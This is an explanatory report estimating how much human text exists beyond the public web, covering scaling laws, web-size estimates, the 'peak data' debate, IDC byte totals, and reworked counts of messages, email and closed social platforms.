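# How much usable human data lies outside the public web

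## What counts as usable human data, and how much of it is on the public web?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous number of examples, most of which have so far come from the public web, meaning pages that anyone can open without an account or payment. Developers have used more of this text for almost every new generation of models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and Elon Musk have both said that the supply is used up.

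People have also written and said a great deal that never reached a public page. Some of it is non-public data, which is digital but kept behind a login, paywall or contract, or inside a company. Some is undigitized, and survives only on paper, film or tape, or as page images without machine-readable text. All estimates of these quantities are rough, including those for the public web. The public web is the natural baseline because its estimates rest on the best measurements.

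### Tokens, pretraining and scaling laws

Models read text as tokens, which are short strings of characters produced by a program called a tokenizer. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. For *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper revised in 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) sampled web pages and found about 4.4 characters per token and 5.5 per word, counting the space, so a token is about 0.8 of an English word. A 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens (1T) is about eight million such novels.

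The ratio varies with the language and the tokenizer. By the same paper's count, GPT-4's tokenizer covers 4.3 characters per token in an English book but only 2.1 in modern Chinese poetry. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 12.5T tokens of training text and a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. Most other tokenizers would produce more tokens from the same text, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable.

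Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model is given a stretch of text, predicts the next token, and is adjusted slightly based on its error. This repeats for trillions of tokens. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. Ordinary writing is useful in bulk because nobody has to label it.

The appetite for more text comes largely from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power. The best-known one is the work of Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. They found that for a fixed budget of computing power the loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens for each parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Researchers still use the rule: the models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) get about 20 billion tokens for each billion parameters. Since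 training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the rule fixes how much data goes with a given amount of computing power C:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Doubling the data therefore means using four times the computing power. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, over a thousand times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, would need about 400 trillion tokens.

For a small body of text, the rule limits the size of the model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) collected 3.1 billion words of Polish written before 1918. Its 349-million-parameter model already has 19.2 distinct tokens per parameter, almost exactly the recommended ratio, and training anything larger meant repeating the text more often than the researchers wanted.

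Demand for text can exceed what the scaling law implies, because commercial developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They do this because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of its parameters for any one token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, nearly 700 for each parameter in use.

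### Stock, flow and the five tests

An estimate of human data can refer to a stock, the amount in storage at one moment, or to a flow, the amount people produce in a period such as a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the flow of text onto the internet in 2024 was 180T to 500T tokens, and that the stock by then was about 3,100T, roughly ten years' output at that rate.

The stock of text on the web doesn't necessarily grow just because people add pages every day. By one long-running method of measurement, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may account for this (studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year), that Google may hold its index to a fixed size, or that the method may miss growth outside the West. Paying people to write much more would be expensive for developers. Ten million people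 typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70T words in a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Only part of any stock is usable. To count as usable human data, material has to pass five tests:

1. It exists. Somebody wrote it, said it or recorded it, and a copy survives.
2. It is in machine-readable form.
3. Someone who trains models can get it.
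4. The law permits the use.
5. Training on it improves a model.

An unrecorded telephone call fails immediately because it left no data. Machines can't read a box of letters in a county archive until somebody scans them and converts the images to text. A hospital's discharge notes are already digital text, but the hospital controls them, and privacy law may forbid their use even if the hospital is willing to share them. A newsletter sent to a million people may pass every other test and still not improve a model, because a second copy adds almost nothing to the first. If half of some body of material passed each test, and the tests were independent, about 3% would pass all five.

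Paying for scanning or a license can also change some of the answers, but money cannot recover what nobody kept. The following sections apply the tests to one kind of material at a time.

Public web pages exist, are digital and are open to crawlers, so they pass the first three tests almost by definition. Whether the law permits training on them is disputed. The remaining questions are how many pages there are and how many of them improve a model.

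### Counting the public web

Villalobos and colleagues give three figures for 2024, before any allowance for quality.

| Estimate | Median | 95% interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T tokens | 100T to 260T | An open archive of web pages, the basis of most open training sets |
| Indexed web | 510T tokens | 130T to 2,100T | The pages that search engines list |
| Whole web | 3,100T tokens | 1,900T to 5,200T | Text that people have uploaded, including text on closed platforms |

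Google does not publish how many pages it indexes, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number. They took 100 words of varying rarity, worked out how often each occurs in a large sample of clean web documents, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears in one document in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from single words ranged from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages, with a median of 250 billion. Villalobos and colleagues used the result counts from Google's interface for programmers, which are about twice as high as those on its ordinary search page.

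An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the code and layout are removed. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so that is about 1,750 tokens per page.

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440T tokens

The published median is 510T, higher than the 440T from the multiplication above, and Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from their method. They treated each input as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, drew random values from all of them many times, and took the median result. The middle of such a curve is the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval, which for two of the inputs differs from the central value used above. The middle is near 350 billion for pages and near 3.2 for bytes per token, whose interval is 2 to 5. Fewer bytes per token means more tokens. Curves that followed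 both intervals exactly would give about 780T, so these two inputs could more than account for the gap. The full formula also includes growth of between 0 and 10% a year, and three years at 5% would on its own raise 440T to about 510T. The gap is small compared with the estimate's interval, whose top is sixteen times its bottom.

The same calculation reproduces the figure for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion distinct addresses: 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 is 131T. Epoch AI gives a higher estimate on its data trends page, hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. This is probably because the archive contains repeats. It holds over 250 billion captured pages, and many must be the same address on different dates.

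Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the whole web from its users instead of its pages. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate how much text internet users uploaded in 2024, scaled that figure to earlier years by the number of users, and added up the years. This assumes that the average user has always written about as much as in 2024. The total, 3,100T, also includes a great deal of text that no crawler can reach, so it is an upper bound on the public web and a poor estimate of its size. The indexed web is the better baseline.

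### From raw text to effective stock

Much of what a crawler collects is spam, boilerplate or copies. Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as higher quality than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model. They call this definition vague, but it allows experiments. In one that they rely on, Marion and colleagues (2023) used ordinary filters to reduce part of Common Crawl to 20% of its size, then discarded half of what was left based on how predictable each text was to a language model. Training on the remaining 10% gave the best model, and adding the discarded text seemed no better than repeating the best text. From this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text (text with repeated and near-identical passages removed) before performance suffers much.

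Training on the same text several times increases the effective supply of data, though the model gains less from each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a scaling law for repeated data and found that multiple passes can be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much data as a single pass. Reaching the upper end would take far more passes than developers normally make, so Villalobos and colleagues cap the multiplier at 5.

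Applying both adjustments gives the effective stock. Keeping 10% to 40% of 510T tokens leaves 51T to 204T tokens of distinct, useful text, with a middle value of about 100T. Training on it repeatedly multiplies its value by 3 to 5, which raises the middle value to about 400T, the figure in the paper's charts. The summary published with the revision gives 300T, with a 90% interval from 100T to 1,000T (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). It puts the gain from repetition at 2 to 5 times, which would lower the middle value to about 320T and probably explains the difference.

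These adjustments raised the estimate thirtyfold in two years. In 2022 the same group thought high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, and estimated about 10T tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the work on repetition raised it again. The increase came from new evidence on what improves a model, not from similar growth in the web. Anyone estimating how much of an archive or a mail server is usable faces the same difficulty with much less evidence.

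*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project combined 152 open datasets holding 25.25T tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13T of them, about 8%, and a search for leaked test answers removed another 0.014T. The team then sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality and ran about 1,000 small training experiments to learn how often to draw on each group. Held regards many low-quality documents as still useful, since a model will encounter messy text in use. A single cutoff between 10% and 40% for the "usable" share of the web is therefore a simplification, because in practice the question is how often to use each part.

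### How much developers already use

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are about a third the size of the distinct, useful text on the indexed web, which is roughly 100T tokens. Epoch AI lists 0.37T tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, 16T for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and, in April 2025, 30T for Meta's Llama 4 and 36T for Alibaba's Qwen3. It also lists 150T for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that looks like a mistaken estimate, because it lists 23T for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

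The training sets disclosed in 2026 are no bigger. DeepSeek used 32T and 33T tokens for its two V4 models. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had 30T, all from public or licensed human-made sources with no synthetic (model-written) data, according to the model card quoted by The Stack. Its total is therefore an unusually clean measure of human text in use. Other totals mix human and synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 17T training tokens, for which the developers generated over 8T tokens of synthetic text.

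Epoch AI puts the long-run growth of training sets at 3.7 times a year. At that pace, the 36 trillion tokens of spring 2025 would have passed 130 trillion a year later, but the disclosed sets have not grown. A shortage of good text could explain this. Developers may also have found better uses for their computing power than training on more web pages, or those with the biggest datasets may have stopped reporting their size, as OpenAI and Google did with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

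### The "peak data" claim

Sutskever argued in December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, that data was running short. He said pretraining in its present form would end because computing power keeps growing while the data does not, since there is "but one internet" (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). He compared data to fossil fuel and said the field had reached "peak data". He also thought existing data could still take AI further (Low, 2024), a qualification that most retellings leave out.

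Musk went further a few weeks later, saying in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training." PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) reports that he said this had happened the previous year.

Taken literally, Musk's version does not fit the estimates even for the public web. The largest training set on Epoch AI's list for 2024 has 18T tokens, less than a fifth of the useful text on the indexed web by the estimate above, although an undisclosed set may have been larger. Sutskever's version, which is about growth rates, holds up better. If the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year while training sets double or triple each year, training sets will catch up within a few years, whatever the exact amount of text on the web. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to happen around 2028.

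Pretraining has not stalled. OpenAI has published the loss of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on code that it kept out of training, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads these results as confirming that progress continues. They count against the prediction that pretraining will soon end, but they are weaker evidence about the supply of human text, since loss also falls with more computing power, better algorithms and synthetic data.

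Both men spoke as though nearly all human writing were on the internet. Whether human data is close to exhausted depends at least as much on the material outside the public web, which has no equivalent of Google's index to sample from.

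## How can anyone measure data that cannot be crawled?

Villalobos and colleagues could estimate the size of the indexed web because Google reports how many pages contain a given word. Nobody offers a similar service for private mailboxes, company servers or county archives. People have to use indirect evidence to estimate how much these hold, and they use four methods.

A top-down count starts from a large total that someone already tracks, such as disks sold or data created in a year, and then estimates which part of it matters.

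A bottom-up count starts from people and their habits. In 2024 the blog Educating Silicon used this method to estimate how much people talk, as part of an attempt to add up all the text in the world. There are 8.1 billion people, about 90% of them are old enough to speak, and each speaks about 16,000 words a day. That comes to about 115 trillion words a day, of which perhaps 1% is recorded in any form.

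An inventory starts from a catalogue, such as Google Patents, which lists 13 million granted patents and 7.7 million applications. At about 12,000 words each, the length of a modern application, these would total 248 billion words. Educating Silicon lowers the figure to about 150 billion, or 0.2T tokens, because some inventions appear in both lists and older patents are shorter.

A disclosed count is a number that the data's holder has made public. A lawsuit may force a company to state how many books it copied, and a firm that sells its archive has to tell buyers how many documents they will get. Other holders publish the number voluntarily. PACER, the online record system of the US federal courts, had over a billion documents by 2014, averaging 9.1 pages each. Educating Silicon found about 200 words per page in a small sample and, after allowing for growth, estimated the total at over 2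 trillion words, or 2.7T tokens. At PACER's price of 10 cents a page, a full copy would cost about a billion dollars.

Bottom-up counts, inventories and disclosed counts can be converted fairly directly into words and tokens. The largest claims about unused data rely on top-down counts, which are usually in bytes.

### Counting the world's information in bytes

The best-known early top-down count is *How Much Information?* by Lyman and Varian (2000), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They collected figures for the yearly production of paper, film, optical discs and magnetic storage, estimated how much original material each held, and converted everything to bytes. Their estimate for 1999 was between 1 and 2 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of unique information. All print accounted for only 240 of the 2.1 million terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) in their upper estimate.

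The result depended heavily on how material was converted to digital form and what counted as a copy. A year's new books, about 969,000 titles, came to 39 terabytes as scanned pages, 8 as compressed scans and 1 as plain text. Little of what people keep on their own computers is unique, so estimates for personal computer disks ranged from 7,660 to 766,000 terabytes.

*How Much Information? 2003* (SIMS, 2003), the follow-up from their school at Berkeley, estimated that 5 exabytes of new information were stored in 2002. It also raised the estimate for 1999 to between 2 and 3 exabytes, because the team had found new sources. It estimated a year of email at 400,000 terabytes, up from 11,285 in the first edition. Email is unlikely to have grown 35-fold that quickly, so most of the increase probably came from a change in method.

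SIMS also counted information that people transmit without storing. Telephone calls came to 17.3 exabytes in 2002, yet the same report's table of sizes puts all the words ever spoken at 5 exabytes. The two figures are compatible only if the calls are measured as sound and the words as text. A total in bytes can therefore be almost useless for estimating the number of words.

Hilbert and López published another large inventory in *Science* in 2011 and explained their method in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012). They listed 60 technologies, from vinyl records to mobile phones, multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the capacity of one device, and added up the results. By their revised figures, the world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007.

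Hilbert and López measured the capacity of storage devices, whether full or empty. They had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were, and they did not try to remove duplicates. Bialik (2011) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The World's Information Explosion* that researchers in the field admit both problems. Hilbert and López did correct for compression, which can matter as much. By their figures, the best video format of 2007 needed one sixtieth of the space of uncompressed video, so they counted a megabyte of 1986 video as only 0.0167 megabytes.

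Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, compared eight families of such studies. For the year 2000, one estimate of unique information was about 4 exabytes, while the capacity to store and transmit information was about 1,200 exabytes, 300 times as much. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. Similar figures can be misleading for the same reason. For 2007, the market research firm IDC reported 281 exabytes and Hilbert and López initially reported 295, but IDC had counted data that people created and sent, without adjusting for compression, while Hilbert and López had counted storage space.

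### What IDC counts

IDC's yearly forecast, the Global DataSphere, is now the usual source for statements about how much data the world has. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper sponsored by the disk maker Seagate, defines the DataSphere as all new data captured, created or replicated in a year. IDC estimates how many devices exist in more than 70 categories and how much data each kind creates, copies or plays. The categories include surveillance cameras, medical scanners, digital televisions, video games, phones and petrol pumps. Because replication counts, a million households streaming the same film add about a million copies of it to the total.

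According to IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*, a release from March 2021, people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020 (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Less than 2% of it, under 1.3 zettabytes, survived into 2021. People used the rest once, or machines overwrote it. The world's storage devices could hold only 6.7 zettabytes, about a tenth of the year's total.

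IDC expected the yearly flow to grow by 23% a year and storage capacity by 19.2%. Five years of growth at those rates gives the position in 2025:

64.2 zettabytes × 1.23⁵ ≈ 181 zettabytes created or copied during the year

6.7 zettabytes × 1.192⁵ ≈ 16 zettabytes of storage capacity

IDC's 2018 forecast is close to both. IDC expected 175 zettabytes of data in 2025 and 13.6 zettabytes of business storage. It expected business storage to be over 80% of the world's total storage, which would put that total under 17 zettabytes.

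IDC's more recent figure for 2025 is higher, at 6.9 petabytes (millions of gigabytes) a second, or about 218 zettabytes over the year (Larini, 2026, *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*). Larini, IDC's chief executive, adds that only a tenth of this is original content.

Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Hilbert found that IDC's 2008 study had a single page of notes on method, while the 2011 inventory in *Science* had an appendix of more than 300 pages. IDC sells its 22-page forecast for 2025 to 2029 for $7,500.

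### The claim of a million times more data

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (Trask and Strahm, September 2025) uses totals of this kind to answer the "peak data" argument. Both authors work at OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. The largest training set they found was about 180 terabytes, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, while they write that the world "has digitized an estimated 180-200 zettabytes of data". They conclude that data is not scarce but that AI developers lack access to it. They propose attribution-based control, which would let owners decide which of a model's predictions may draw on their data.

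Dividing 180 zettabytes by 180 terabytes gives a billion, a ratio Trask and Strahm also use for GPT-4 and some other models. Their title uses the more cautious figure of a million, which would be correct if only a thousandth of the total were useful.

The total is the amount of data produced in a year, although Trask and Strahm treat it as the amount that exists. Their figure of 180 zettabytes matches IDC's forecast of what people and machines would create or copy during 2025. For their figure of 200 zettabytes, they link to a Cybersecurity Ventures forecast that the world would store that much by 2025, which is about twelve times the storage capacity that IDC's growth rate implies.

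A larger problem for anyone training a language model is that very little of the total is text. Educating Silicon puts all the text in the world at about 2,000T tokens, most of it private email and messages. At 4 bytes a token:

2,000 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 8 petabytes

180 zettabytes ÷ 8 petabytes ≈ 22 million

Text is therefore about one part in 22 million of the figure that Trask and Strahm use. They allow 6 bytes per token, which raises the estimate for text to 12 petabytes, or one part in 15 million. Using the 16 zettabytes of storage capacity instead of the yearly flow makes the first fraction 11 times larger, but text is still just one part in two million. Video, sensor readings, software, copies and empty disk space make up the rest.

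The conclusion holds even if the estimate of text is far off. If Educating Silicon's total were a hundred times too low, text would be one part in 225,000. Even the cautious version of the claim requires 180 exabytes of useful data, 22,500 times the 8 petabytes of text. All the world's text is about 67 times the 30T tokens used to train Llama 4 Behemoth, before any filtering for quality.

One measurement seems to support Trask and Strahm. In *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information*, Hilbert (2014) found that text grew from 0.3% of the compressed bits in the world's information channels in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007. These percentages probably describe two-way networks such as the internet. They can't be shares of everything transmitted, because Hilbert and López attribute 93% to 95% of that to television. Hilbert also counts every number in every database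 as text, though most of that isn't writing.

Video and sound contain words, but they use far more bytes per word than plain text. Hilbert's 2015 review cites an estimate that Americans took in 3.6 zettabytes of information outside work in 2008, equivalent to 1,080 trillion words. That is over 3 million bytes per word, compared with five to six for plain text. Many of those words also came from the same broadcasts, which reached millions of homes.

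Trask and Strahm have a reply that this arithmetic does not refute. The private data they mean includes health records, financial transactions, industrial sensor readings and supply chain records. Organizations depend on these records and keep checking them for accuracy, so Trask and Strahm think even a small fraction would be extremely valuable for specialized AI. This is plausible. A model that predicts when a turbine will fail needs readings from turbines, and email cannot replace them. A hospital's records connect symptoms, measurements and treatments with what happened to the patient afterwards, which web pages seldom do.

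The value of such records does not grow in proportion to their size, however. A hospital technology director told IDC that an MRI scan of one patient's head had gone from 2,000 images to over 20,000. IDC estimates that a self-driving car can create over 3 terabytes an hour, so a single car could produce as much data as Meta's 180 terabytes within 60 hours of driving. In the 2018 forecast, over 90 of the 175 zettabytes come from internet-connected devices, which mostly record machines and places rather than what people write or say. Owners do not always value the records enough to keep them. Hilbert's 2014 paper cites estimates that financial and credit card companies discarded 80% to 90% of the data they generated.

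The case for using hospital or bank records therefore depends on what the particular records contain and what a model can learn from them, not on the total in zettabytes.

### How large an error to expect

The ranges in this table are rough judgements, mostly from cases where two people estimated the same thing or one person had to choose between two inputs.

| Method | Likely error | Usual direction |
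|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 3 to 300 times in bytes; far more if someone reads the bytes as text | Too high |
| Bottom-up | About 5 times | Either way |
| Inventory | Up to 2 times for published works; more for archives | Too high where collections overlap |
| Disclosed count | Small for the holder's own total; 3 to 10 times when someone extends it to other years or holders | Either way |

The number of bytes in email can be a poor guide to the number of words. Educating Silicon estimates half a trillion words of email a day, or about 1,000 terabytes of plain text a year. SIMS estimated 400,000 terabytes of email for 2002, when far fewer people used email. A top-down total is useful mainly as an upper limit, because text cannot take up more space than all the storage that exists.

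A bottom-up count goes wrong by multiplying guesses. An estimate of stored email needs the number of messages sent each day, the share that is not spam, the share left after counting a message to several people once, the words per message and the years that people keep their mail. If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the worst case is 2⁵, or 32 times. Independent errors partly cancel, however, and the likely combined error is smaller:

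2^√5 ≈ 4.7

One bad input can account for most of that allowance. Estimates of the spam share range from 50% to 85%, so the share of messages left is between 15% and 50%, and the total can vary more than threefold. Twitter reported in 2018 that the average tweet had 33 characters, about 6 words, but tweets sampled from the blogger's own feed averaged 31.6 words.

Dividing a reported total by the number of people who produced it catches the worst mistakes. Meta's reported 140 billion messages a day would mean that each of its users sends 40. Educating Silicon describes this as too many and assumes that Meta was counting messages received, so that one message to a group chat is counted once for each recipient.

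Inventories are more reliable because librarians have already counted the items, but the length of an item is less certain. Educating Silicon found two DeepMind papers that imply different averages for a book, 120,000 and 167,000 tokens, and could not explain the gap. Counts also depend on definitions. SIMS gave the Library of Congress 19 million books and other print items, while Educating Silicon gives it 39 million print books two decades later, and new purchases probably explain only part of the difference. Adding collections together counts many titles twice, since Google Books already contains most of the Library of Congress's books. Archives are harder to measure because a catalogue may list boxes or collections without the number of pages they hold.

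A disclosed count is usually sound, but extrapolating from it can introduce errors. Facebook said in 2015 that it had 2 trillion searchable posts. Educating Silicon could not tell whether that included replies, and it estimated 2 to 6 trillion for 2024. Extrapolating from part of a collection to the whole is riskier. The German project Open Legal Data holds 50 billion tokens of court decisions and estimates that they are 1% of all German decisions, which implies a total of 5 trillion tokens. That total is right only if the unpublished decisions are about as long on average as the published ones, and courts may well choose their longer and more important decisions for publication.

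## How much text is in private messages, email and closed social platforms?

Two published bottom-up estimates cover most of this material, one by Villalobos and colleagues in an appendix to their paper on the public web and one by Educating Silicon in 2024. Their totals are close, at about 2,400T and 2,000T tokens respectively, but they use different values for many inputs, and the differences happen to roughly cancel.

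| Step | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Instant messages a day | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Words per message | 5.66 | 5.85 |
| Tokens per message | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Share stored | All | 75% |
| Years kept | About 6 | 3 |
| **Stored messages** | **Over 1,000T** | **650T** |
| Emails a day, all kinds | 300 billion | 350 billion |
| Share that is unique human text | 10% | About 3% |
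| Words per email | 50 | 50 |
| Years kept | 1 | 5 |
| **Stored email** | **625T** | **1,200T** |
| **Closed social platforms** | **760T** | **140T (Facebook only)** |

### Instant messages

The two counts of 100 billion messages a day come from different sources. Villalobos and colleagues used a figure that Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, gave in 2020. Educating Silicon added up the daily messages on the large apps (140 billion for Meta, 45 billion for the Chinese app WeChat, 8 billion for Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion for Snapchat) and halved the total of about 200 billion to count each group message only once.

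WhatsApp delivers more messages than people write, because a message to a group goes to every other member. According to NDTV (2020), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that WhatsApp "delivers" close to 100 billion messages a day. Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues (2018) made the best measurement of the gap in *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content*. They copied the records of 6.4 million messages, without the text, from the phones of 111 students. The students sent 38 messages a day and received 107, because more than half of the traffic was in groups of three or more. At that ratio, 200 billion deliveries would be about 70 billion messages written.

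Villalobos and colleagues take their figure of 5.66 words per message from the same study, but they convert it to tokens incorrectly. They multiply by 0.8 and get 4.5 tokens. A token is about 0.8 of a word, so they should have divided, which gives about 7 tokens. The correction raises their estimate of the yearly flow from 165T to about 258T tokens, and of the stock from 1,000T to about 1,600T.

Newer figures suggest a daily total close to the 140 billion messages that Educating Silicon used. When WhatsApp reached 100 billion deliveries a day in 2020, 2.5 billion people used one of Meta's apps each day. That has since risen to 3.64 billion, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Scaling the deliveries by the same proportion gives 146 billion a day. *WhatsApp Key Statistics at a Glance*, from the software vendor TimelinesAI, estimates 100 to 150 billion for WhatsApp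 alone in 2026. Meta (2026) reported a record of 30 million messages a second during the World Cup final, but that peak is about 17 times the average rate for 150 billion a day, so it can't be used to estimate the daily total.

Educating Silicon left out Telegram and the Chinese app QQ, which had 900 million and 554 million monthly users in 2024, according to The Outlier (2024). If their users each received about 50 messages a day, as WhatsApp's do, the two apps would add 70 billion deliveries a day. Including them, people could be writing anywhere from 70 to 140 billion messages a day, and 100 billion remains a fair middle value.

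The average length is less certain. Of the students' messages, 41% had five words or fewer. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020) covers public WhatsApp groups used by Venezuelan refugees. Three quarters of the messages in those groups had 16 words or fewer, but 5.1% had over 100 and 1.1% had over 500, which implies an average of at least 15 words. Many of the long messages were probably announcements that people copied from group to group, so 15 is better as an upper limit for private messages than as a typical value.

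Nobody has measured how many years of messages survive. The students' phones held about 15 months on average, which partly reflects when they joined and how much they had deleted. The median chat in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024), a trial with 36 donated chats, spanned 1.23 years, which is also about 15 months. Educating Silicon's three years is a guess about company servers, and the total given by Villalobos and colleagues implies about six. With three years and six words per message:

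100 billion messages × 7.5 tokens × 365 days × 3 years ≈ 800T tokens

### Email

Villalobos and colleagues assume that a tenth of the world's emails are unique text, averaging 50 words each. This gives 500T words, or 625T tokens, a year. They compare this annual figure with their estimates of stocks, which leaves out email saved from earlier years. Five years of email at that rate would be about 3,100T tokens.

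Educating Silicon does count five years, but from a much smaller daily volume. The blog removes 85% of messages as spam, then three quarters of the rest because one email often goes to several people. That leaves 11 billion emails a day. This calculation also contains an error, since 15% of 350 billion is 52 billion and the blog has 45 billion. Correcting that and some later rounding raises the total from 1,200T tokens to about 1,600T.

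The Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) forecast 392.5 billion emails a day and 4.73 billion users for 2026. Radicati is a market research firm, and its method is proprietary. The forecast works out to 83 emails per user per day, which is more than people write.

Spam made up 45% of global email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Removing it would still leave 46 messages per user. Spam has received most of the discussion, but legitimate automatic mail, such as receipts, login codes and newsletters, requires a larger correction. *When Machines Dominate Humans* (Maarek, 2014) described consumer email as mostly machine-generated.

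For *Our one-billion-email analysis will make you think differently about your inbox*, the web host Hostinger sorted a billion messages from January 2026 by sender. Its filters blocked 56.1% of them. Personal accounts on services such as Gmail and Outlook sent 8.7% of all the messages, and small senders with their own domains sent another 4.3%. Only in these two groups does a person usually write the messages, so people wrote at most about 13% of the traffic. The true share is probably a little lower, because the small senders' mail includes order confirmations. Hostinger's customers may also not be typical, since large employers mostly use other providers.

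Applying 13% to Radicati's forecast gives 51 billion human-written deliveries a day. If each email reaches four inboxes on average, as Educating Silicon assumes, people write about 13 billion emails a day, or 2.7 per user. Four is a guess, and the total would double with two inboxes per email or halve with eight.

Both estimates use 50 words per email, which may be too low. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) examined replies between pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. The median reply had 43 words, and a minority of very long replies raised the mean to 153. The mean is the right figure for calculating total text, but this one is probably too high because the automatic removal of quoted text missed some of it and the sample included only regular correspondents. A value of 85 words is roughly midway between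 50 and 153 on a logarithmic scale.

12.8 billion emails × 85 words ÷ 0.8 × 365 days ≈ 500T tokens a year

Five years of this is about 2,500T tokens, which would mean the average email user writes 230 words a day. That is possible but seems high, since many people have an address only to sign up for things. The true figure is more likely to be below 2,500T than above it.

The five years are again a guess, because some people keep decades of mail and others lose theirs when they abandon an account. Storage limits have a modest effect. Yahoo has cut its mailboxes from 1 terabyte to 20 gigabytes, according to Benchmark Email's *Inbox Shake-Up*, but 20 gigabytes would hold about 5 billion tokens of plain text, far more than anyone writes. Mailboxes fill up with attachments, but a user who deletes old mail in bulk to make room loses the text too.

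### Closed social platforms

The two estimates of Facebook's text, 100T and 140T tokens, are closer than their inputs imply. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 3 billion users each write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month for ten years. Those inputs give about 70T tokens, which they round up to 100T. Educating Silicon reaches 140T tokens by assuming 6 trillion posts, the top of its range for 2024, with 17.5 words each.

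The estimates use very different numbers of posts. One post a month from 3 billion people makes 360 billion posts in ten years, less than a fifth of the 2 trillion that Facebook reported in 2015. The totals agree only because Villalobos and colleagues also count comments and assume much longer posts.

Their figure of 760T for all closed platforms is more speculative. They estimate the text on four sites and divide each estimate by the site's share of global web traffic. If Facebook has 100T tokens and 3.6% of traffic, the whole web would have about 3,000T. The same calculation gives 580T from Instagram, 1,370T from Twitter and 140T from Reddit, and the geometric mean of the four is 760T.

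Traffic is a poor measure of how much text people write. YouTube and Google's search page get huge numbers of visits, but their visitors write relatively little. Villalobos and colleagues expect these figures to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Their Reddit total also doesn't match its inputs. They give 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day at 21 tokens each, which makes about 5 billion tokens a year, but they report 75 billion. If 5 billion were correct, the combined estimate would fall from 760T to about 380T.

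Adding up individual platforms gives a much lower total. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 125T for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter together. Educating Silicon estimates 189T for Facebook, Twitter and the Chinese site Weibo, and puts the average Weibo post at about 38 words, six times its figure for Twitter. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter have added perhaps 12T a year since 2024. Meta's newest platform, Threads, now has 500 million monthly users, but they would write less than 2T a year if they posted at the same rate as Twitter users.

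Adding up the platforms directly therefore gives at least 150T for late 2026, not counting many smaller ones. Extrapolating from traffic gives an upper figure of about 800T, and the middle of that range is about 350T.

### A reworked total

The table combines the inputs. The low and high totals treat the errors as independent.

| Store | Inputs (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
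| Instant messages | 70, 100 or 140 billion a day; 5.7, 6 or 15 words; 1.25, 3 or 6 years | 300T | 800T | 2,700T |
| Email | 6.4, 12.8 or 25.5 billion a day; 50, 85 or 153 words; 2.5, 5 or 10 years | 800T | 2,500T | 8,000T |
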